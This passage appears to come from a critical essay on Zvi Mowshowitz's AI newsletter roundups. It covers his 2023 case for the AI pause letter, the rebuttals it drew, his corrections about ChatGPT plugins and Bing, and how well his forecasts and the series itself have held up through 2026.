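Mowshowitz was glad the letter existed. He expected the pause itself to do little, because labs could keep collecting data, improving GPT-4 and building plugins, and might train a better GPT-5 six months later as a result. He made this point against critics who thought the pause would badly damage progress. He wanted the pause because competitors would learn from it that they could agree on something. He argued that agreements take practice, so people who will need one later should start while it still seems too early.

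He also thought training was the right thing to limit. Few organisations can train a very large model, because it is slow and expensive and takes specialised equipment, expertise and good data. Once a model is out, almost anyone can build on it. This is probably the best practical argument in the post, and it fits what he had found with plugins, which was that developers could already do most of what he feared.

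He disliked two things about the text. The institute had mixed worries about propaganda and lost jobs with the worry that AI might kill everyone, and he thought these needed very different responses. He was confident that it had done so on purpose, since a pause in training could serve both. According to the notes to his interview about the letter, The Futurati Podcast's *Should we halt progress in AI?*, the aim was to attract more signatures. He also objected to the burden of proof. The institute wanted developers to be confident that a powerful system's effects would be positive, and he doubted that any major technology could meet that standard in advance. He would instead have asked for certainty that people could contain a new system and that it posed no existential risk. He wrote that anyone who wanted a complete halt should say so.

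### The case against it

Mowshowitz sorted the objections he had seen into reasonable ones and bad ones. Several of the reasonable ones concerned what would happen after six months. If training stopped for a long time while chips kept improving, the first new model might be a much bigger advance than any single step would have been without the pause. OpenAI might also lose its lead during a long pause, which would matter if it was more likely than its rivals to slow down voluntarily at the right moment. He thought neither worry applied much to a six-month pause. That is fair, but he valued the pause mainly as a step towards longer restraint, and he admitted that he had no easy answer to the first worry if the pause was long.

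Leopold Aschenbrenner worried that asking for a pause so early would make later alarms less effective. Mowshowitz reported this worry without replying to it directly. His argument for starting early is a partial answer, though it doesn't cover what happens to public trust if nothing goes wrong for several years. Jessica Taylor thought language models were a distraction from AGI, so slowing them down could bring AGI closer. Mowshowitz agreed that anyone who believed this should not sign the letter.

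The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether the reasoning for a pause would also have stopped the printing press, why the pause should last six months, and when it could end. Mowshowitz replied that the reasoning did not apply to the printing press, because it had never threatened to kill everyone. He defended six months on the grounds that six weeks would achieve nothing and nobody would agree to six years. He said training could resume when robust checks showed that systems were nowhere near a dangerous threshold, but did not say what those checks would be.

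Tyler Cowen was the letter's most energetic opponent, and Mowshowitz treated him as the opposition's de facto leader. Cowen argued that regulation does not work as intended, that China might gain, and that temporary government programmes often become permanent. He also wanted some analysis of the politics. Mowshowitz compared that demand to refusing a ceasefire until everyone had settled the later trade agreement. He said the pause was a first step that nobody was proposing to enforce politically, because the idea was for the four or fewer organisations able to train a model it covered to agree among themselves.

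This reply overlooks the letter's request that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories failed to agree, although Mowshowitz had reproduced the letter in full at the top of his post. He himself saw little chance of a voluntary pause, so a government moratorium would have been needed, and Cowen's doubts about government applied to that. Mowshowitz was also too quick to reject, as simply false, the claim that companies could not legally agree to a pause. Company directors are not obliged to pursue profit at any risk, but competition law does restrict agreements between rivals to hold back products.

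The technology writer Jon Stokes raised the more basic problem that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". In *AI #5*, Mowshowitz suggested limiting how well a model could predict the next word, a measure OpenAI could already forecast. Regulators or laboratories could instead cap computing power, data and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), either separately or together in a formula. Such a rule would be workable, though he acknowledged that developers could still improve a model in other ways after training it.

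### What he now wanted from regulation

In February, Mowshowitz had expected regulators to miss the real issues. By *AI #4*, he was considering whether bad regulation might be useful. He normally objected to such regulation because established companies take control of the rules, competition falls and progress slows. With AI, he roughly wanted slower progress and less competition, and he did not much care if a few large companies made more money. But he had doubts about the people who would write the rules, and cited American shipping law and cookie warnings.

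He repeated the argument when he wrote about the letter. He still had a low opinion of regulators. In *AI #5*, published the same day, he mocked a warning from the US Federal Trade Commission that companies should consider whether to sell AI tools that people could use for fraud. He thought one could say much the same about a printing press. On almost every other subject he sided with the people who wanted to build faster, and he admitted that the usual arguments for restriction gave him an urge to go full speed ahead. The change since February was fairly narrow. He now saw a use for regulation that slowed the training of large models, even if regulators did it clumsily.

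### A separate post or a place in the roundup

Mowshowitz covered GPT-4 in a roundup a week after its release. Plugins arrived two days after that roundup, so a separate post let him respond sooner. He had also said in *AI #3* that he wanted readers to be able to link to a single argument.

Mowshowitz published his post on the pause letter on the same day as *AI #5*, so speed does not explain why the letter got its own post. He did favor speed in writing the post, saying that he was still thinking everything through and that "good thoughts now seem better than great thoughts next week". For the same reason, he put off discussing Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, noting only that Yudkowsky considered the letter a step in the right direction but would not sign it because six months was far too little.

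Separate posts could reach people who would not have opened a 31-section roundup. The host of The Futurati Podcast invited Mowshowitz on after reading his analysis of the pause letter. But Mowshowitz had not got to Stokes's objection in time for that post, so he answered it in section 28 of *AI #5*. Readers who followed a link to the post would have found a long defence of the pause without his explanation of which models it would cover.

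## Errors, corrections and use as a record

Mowshowitz wrote too fast to consult specialists, so he relied on readers to find his mistakes after he published. The best-documented case is his post on ChatGPT plugins, which he only partly corrected.

### "I was wrong"

Mowshowitz had argued in the second half of that post that plugins added little new danger, because there was "nothing OpenAI is doing here that can't be done by the user". A commenter on LessWrong called this "straight misinformation". Before plugins, a developer who wanted GPT-4 to use a tool had to describe it in the prompt. The description took up part of the context window, the limited text a model can take in at once, and a model that misunderstood the tool would keep making the same mistake. The commenter argued that OpenAI had instead trained the model to use plugins, which no user could do, and cited a blog post by Stephen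 Wolfram, whose company made one of the first plugins.

Mowshowitz thanked the commenter and promised to update his post after reading Wolfram's. He also asked them to write "this is wrong" in future instead of talking about misinformation. In the revised post he said he had presumed OpenAI was relying on prompts, and wrote, "I was wrong." He now thought plugins were substantially stronger than anything users could improvise.

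Another commenter doubted the objection and asked where Wolfram had said this. To them, Wolfram seemed to be describing an ordinary program that sends a question to his software, has the language model check the result, and tries again if there is an error. The objector admitted to inferring the training because plugins would not work without it. A single description could fill an eighth of the context window, they argued, so the model could hardly read all of them for every question. Someone pointed out that users switch on each plugin themselves, so most descriptions never reach the model. The best evidence came later in the thread, when someone quoted OpenAI's phrase, "An experimental model that knows when and how to use plugins".

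That phrase supports the objector's main point, though it doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model. Mowshowitz was right to revise the post, but he left the original sentence in place, so he still tells readers that users can do everything OpenAI is doing and, a few paragraphs later, that they can't. He also wrote that plugins save part of the context window, which is doubtful because ChatGPT still received a description of each plugin the user had switched on.

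A different commenter suspected that even the title, "GPT-4 Plugs In", was wrong. The plugin model had a green icon instead of GPT-4's black one, seemed faster and had no usage limit. Someone replied that it was GPT-4, but neither offered proof.

### Which copy to quote

Mowshowitz kept his posts on his Substack and WordPress blogs, and LessWrong imported a copy. When he edited the blogs, the LessWrong copy didn't change until somebody re-imported it. He told LessWrong readers of *AI #1* that he was editing it in response to late feedback, that the changes so far were minor, and that Substack had the newest version. After later revising the plugins post, he left a note for the forum's moderators that it was ready for re-import.

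The Substack and LessWrong copies of *AI #1* still differ. In both, Mowshowitz mentions a speculation that Bing was in effect using published reports of its chats as memory, but he adds that this is "probably technically accurate" only on Substack. The LessWrong copy also lacks the suggestion that Microsoft's daily message limit might be about cutting costs. The first difference matters more because he had promised to make his level of confidence clear, and he did not mark the change.

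Anyone quoting *AI #1* should say whether they are using the Substack or the LessWrong copy and, where the two differ, treat Substack as closer to Mowshowitz's final view. Readers still need the LessWrong copy for the objections, although some commenters may have been answering wording that he later changed.

### Small errors in AI #1

Mowshowitz corrected one of the Bing examples in *AI #1* on Substack but not on LessWrong. He had described it as a request for a translation from Russian, and in the Substack copy he added in brackets that the text was actually Ukrainian. The LessWrong copy still has only the original description. A commenter there wrote that the user had asked for a translation from English into Ukrainian. If so, Mowshowitz also had the direction of the translation wrong, and his note doesn't correct that.

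Mowshowitz gave the fall in Microsoft's share price from $272 to $258 as 4%, but it is about 5%, and both copies still have the wrong figure. The error hardly affects his point, because he was comparing the fall with a 10% drop in Google's shares after a faulty demonstration. His use of the comparison to show that investors misjudge AI is less convincing. One commenter replied that language models make searches much more expensive and threaten the advertising income Google depends on, which would be a good reason to sell its shares. Mowshowitz himself had written earlier in the post that chat was dangerous for search revenue.

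He also misspelled names, which makes the text harder to search. The section on Marvin von Hagen is headed "Marvin von Hegan", and Arvind Narayanan appears once as "Nrayanan".

A more important limitation is that Mowshowitz had not used the new Bing when he wrote *AI #1*, because he was still on the waiting list. He mentions this only in passing, in a section on the future of search. His account of how the chatbot behaved therefore relies entirely on what other people had chosen to publish.

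### Hanson's complaint

The economist Robin Hanson objected that the choice of opinions in *AI #1* made it look as if reasonable people feared AI and everyone else had bad arguments, when the real debate was about how worried to be. In *AI #2*, Mowshowitz called the complaint very reasonable and tried to answer it.

Mowshowitz believed that disaster was highly probable but not close to certain, and he accepted most other estimates as reasonable, including Paul Christiano's view that things would probably turn out fine. He would have considered even a 50% chance of disaster great news, but he thought that a 10% chance should still dominate people's thinking about AI. He didn't want anyone to reason this way about a 0.001% chance, because he agreed that people should resist "Pascal's mugging", in which someone uses enormous stakes to make a tiny probability outweigh everything else.

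Mowshowitz did not accept the views of people who dismissed the danger of AI or thought it would almost certainly work out fine. He also rejected public statements by the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft, and wrote, "I strongly believe I am not cherry-picking."

He had a point, because the people running the leading companies are obvious choices to quote. But Hanson had complained about the lack of good arguments on the other side, and Mowshowitz gave very little argument for that side. He mentioned Christiano without explaining why Christiano was more hopeful. Elsewhere in *AI #2* he wrote that Hanson would have been his first pick for someone who could state the worried side's case accurately and still think disaster extremely unlikely, although he didn't know Hanson's estimate. If someone that well informed could hold such a view, readers needed to see the reasons for it.

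Mowshowitz's rules for the series made the imbalance worse, because they gave a regular section to bad arguments but none to the best case against his own view. The roundups are a good record of what people worried about AI thought of the sceptics in early 2023, but they are a poor source for the sceptics' own reasoning.

### Three forecasts

In *AI #2*, Mowshowitz asked how a Chinese company could build a language model when state censors forbade many true statements and one lapse could ruin the company. His short answer was "you don't." He thought methods like RLHF could make a model follow almost any rules by default, but could not stop determined users from getting around them. "If this model is true", he wrote, China would be unable to deploy "anything all that useful". He had also said the task would be impossible only if the censors refused to compromise a little. His executive summary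 left out both conditions and simply welcomed the news from China.

The forecast was wrong. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that nearly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best American models, on many benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in the contents list of *AI #193* that another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, had been able to compromise the Firefox browser. The censors may have tolerated more mistakes than he supposed, in which case the condition he attached to the forecast was not met. But he had expected censorship to keep Chinese companies from pushing AI capabilities forward, and it did not.

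Mowshowitz made his forecast about false answers, or hallucinations, in reply to Hanson, who doubted that ChatGPT would have much impact while it made things up. Mowshowitz expected "dramatic and rapid improvement" over the next few years. He thought cutting the rate from 20% to 2% was very achievable and that he could do it himself with one excellent programmer. He didn't expect models to become as reliable as a self-driving car has to be, so they still wouldn't suit anyone who needed a system that never made mistakes. He had refused in *AI #1* to share his ideas for reducing false answers, but he now suggested that companies could pay people to check answers during RLHF, punish falsehoods harshly and give partial credit for "I don't know".

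He was right about the direction, but the size of the improvement is hard to score because he named no test, and the 20% seems to have been an illustration. The closest baseline he had reported was a news test in which Bing failed on 7 of 15 answers, but that test counted an answer with one wrong detail the same as one that was entirely wrong. Models now do work that would have been hopeless at that error rate. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic had then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. However, a computer checks each line of such a proof, so this is poor evidence about how often a model invents facts when nobody is checking.

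Mowshowitz also wrote that plugins would be "huge" for users. OpenAI withdrew them in April 2024, about a year after announcing them, and directed users to customised versions of ChatGPT instead. If he meant the product, he was wrong, but the idea behind it, letting a model act through other companies' services, did become important. His weekly posts now have a regular section on agents, where he wrote in *AI #196* that buying and selling by AI systems on people's behalf was rising rapidly. His practical forecast was therefore better than the history of plugins alone suggests, though it took much longer to come true than readers in March 2023 might have expected.

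### Who used the roundups

People began using *AI #1* as a reference almost at once. The Effective Altruism Forum is a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, many of whom worry about AI. The compiler of its weekly summaries described *AI #1* as a long collection of examples of Bing's behaviour and people's reactions, written for newcomers. In March, the same compiler's review of seven months of AI safety discussion covered the Bing episode in a few sentences and referred readers to Mowshowitz for the "play-by-play".

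A LessWrong reader who had read all of *AI #1* in February later returned to thank Mowshowitz for compiling it, and said the Bing episode had prompted them to look deeper into AI safety. A new member of Anthropic's product team, which Mowshowitz had criticised in the post, replied in a personal capacity and offered to meet people from the forum. Another reader continued the record in a comment, adding at least ten updates on what Elon Musk, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others were saying about AI.

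It is harder to tell whether Mowshowitz reached the newcomers he was writing for. One reader called *AI #1* extremely helpful but dropped a plan to discuss Bing with friends who weren't very interested in AI, fearing that some people would believe the chatbot if it told them it was sentient. The roundups would also have been difficult for these friends, because they were very long and had headings such as "Bad AI NotKillEveryoneism Takes", which mean little to anyone who hasn't followed the argument.

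### From AI #5 to AI #197

Mowshowitz published *AI #197* on 3 December 2026, exactly 192 weeks after *AI #5*. The first five issues came out at irregular intervals, but the series has since averaged one issue a week. The format is still recognisable. *AI #196* had 31 sections, the same number as *AI #5*, including "They Took Our Jobs" and "The Lighter Side". LessWrong listed the reading time of *AI #195* (2026) as 61 minutes, one minute shorter than *AI #3*.

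Mowshowitz now covers far more outside the weekly issue. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) began with several paragraphs on the week's news and links to his standalone posts, whereas *AI #2* had a short numbered summary. He also writes a monthly roundup of subjects other than AI. He has sometimes divided a weekly issue in two, as with *AI #156 Part 2*. In *AI #157: Burn the Boats*, he wrote that he would have split that issue too but was behind, with posts on two new models still to come. A reader who called the blog "extremely valuable" told him that its least useful posts were those responding to a model within a week of its release.

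In March 2023, Mowshowitz preferred to publish good thoughts right away rather than great ones a week later, but he no longer always puts speed first. In *AI #195*, he said he would wait a week to cover the abilities of OpenAI's newest models so that people had time to use them. In *AI #197*, he postponed a full account of new discoveries about breaking encryption until the situation was clearer, and told readers to upgrade their cryptography in the meantime.

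He has also changed how he labels the disagreement that Hanson complained about. *AI #196* has sections called "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" and "Other People Are Not as Worried About AI Killing Everyone". These headings are more neutral than "bad takes", but his opinions are still easy to find. In the contents of *AI #156 Part 2*, his whole description of the section on unworried people was "Alas, Jensen Huang", referring to Nvidia's chief executive.

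Mowshowitz's own position has changed more than the format of his roundups. In 2023 he described himself as an amateur. In *AI #196* he wrote that he was thankful to be "trusted to curate and bring this information to you", to have people listen to his advice in public and in private, and to distribute remarkably large amounts of money to causes he believes in. He recommends where donors' money should go through a service called Lightcone Commons. In *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that AI "has to be my central focus", but that other things mattered too, partly because people need hope for the future. He gave much of that post to a fundraising letter from Balsa Research, a small policy group he founded, which wanted $650,000 for its own work, not for the blog. He is open about these roles, but they matter when reading the later issues because he now helps direct money and gives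 private advice in the field he reports on.
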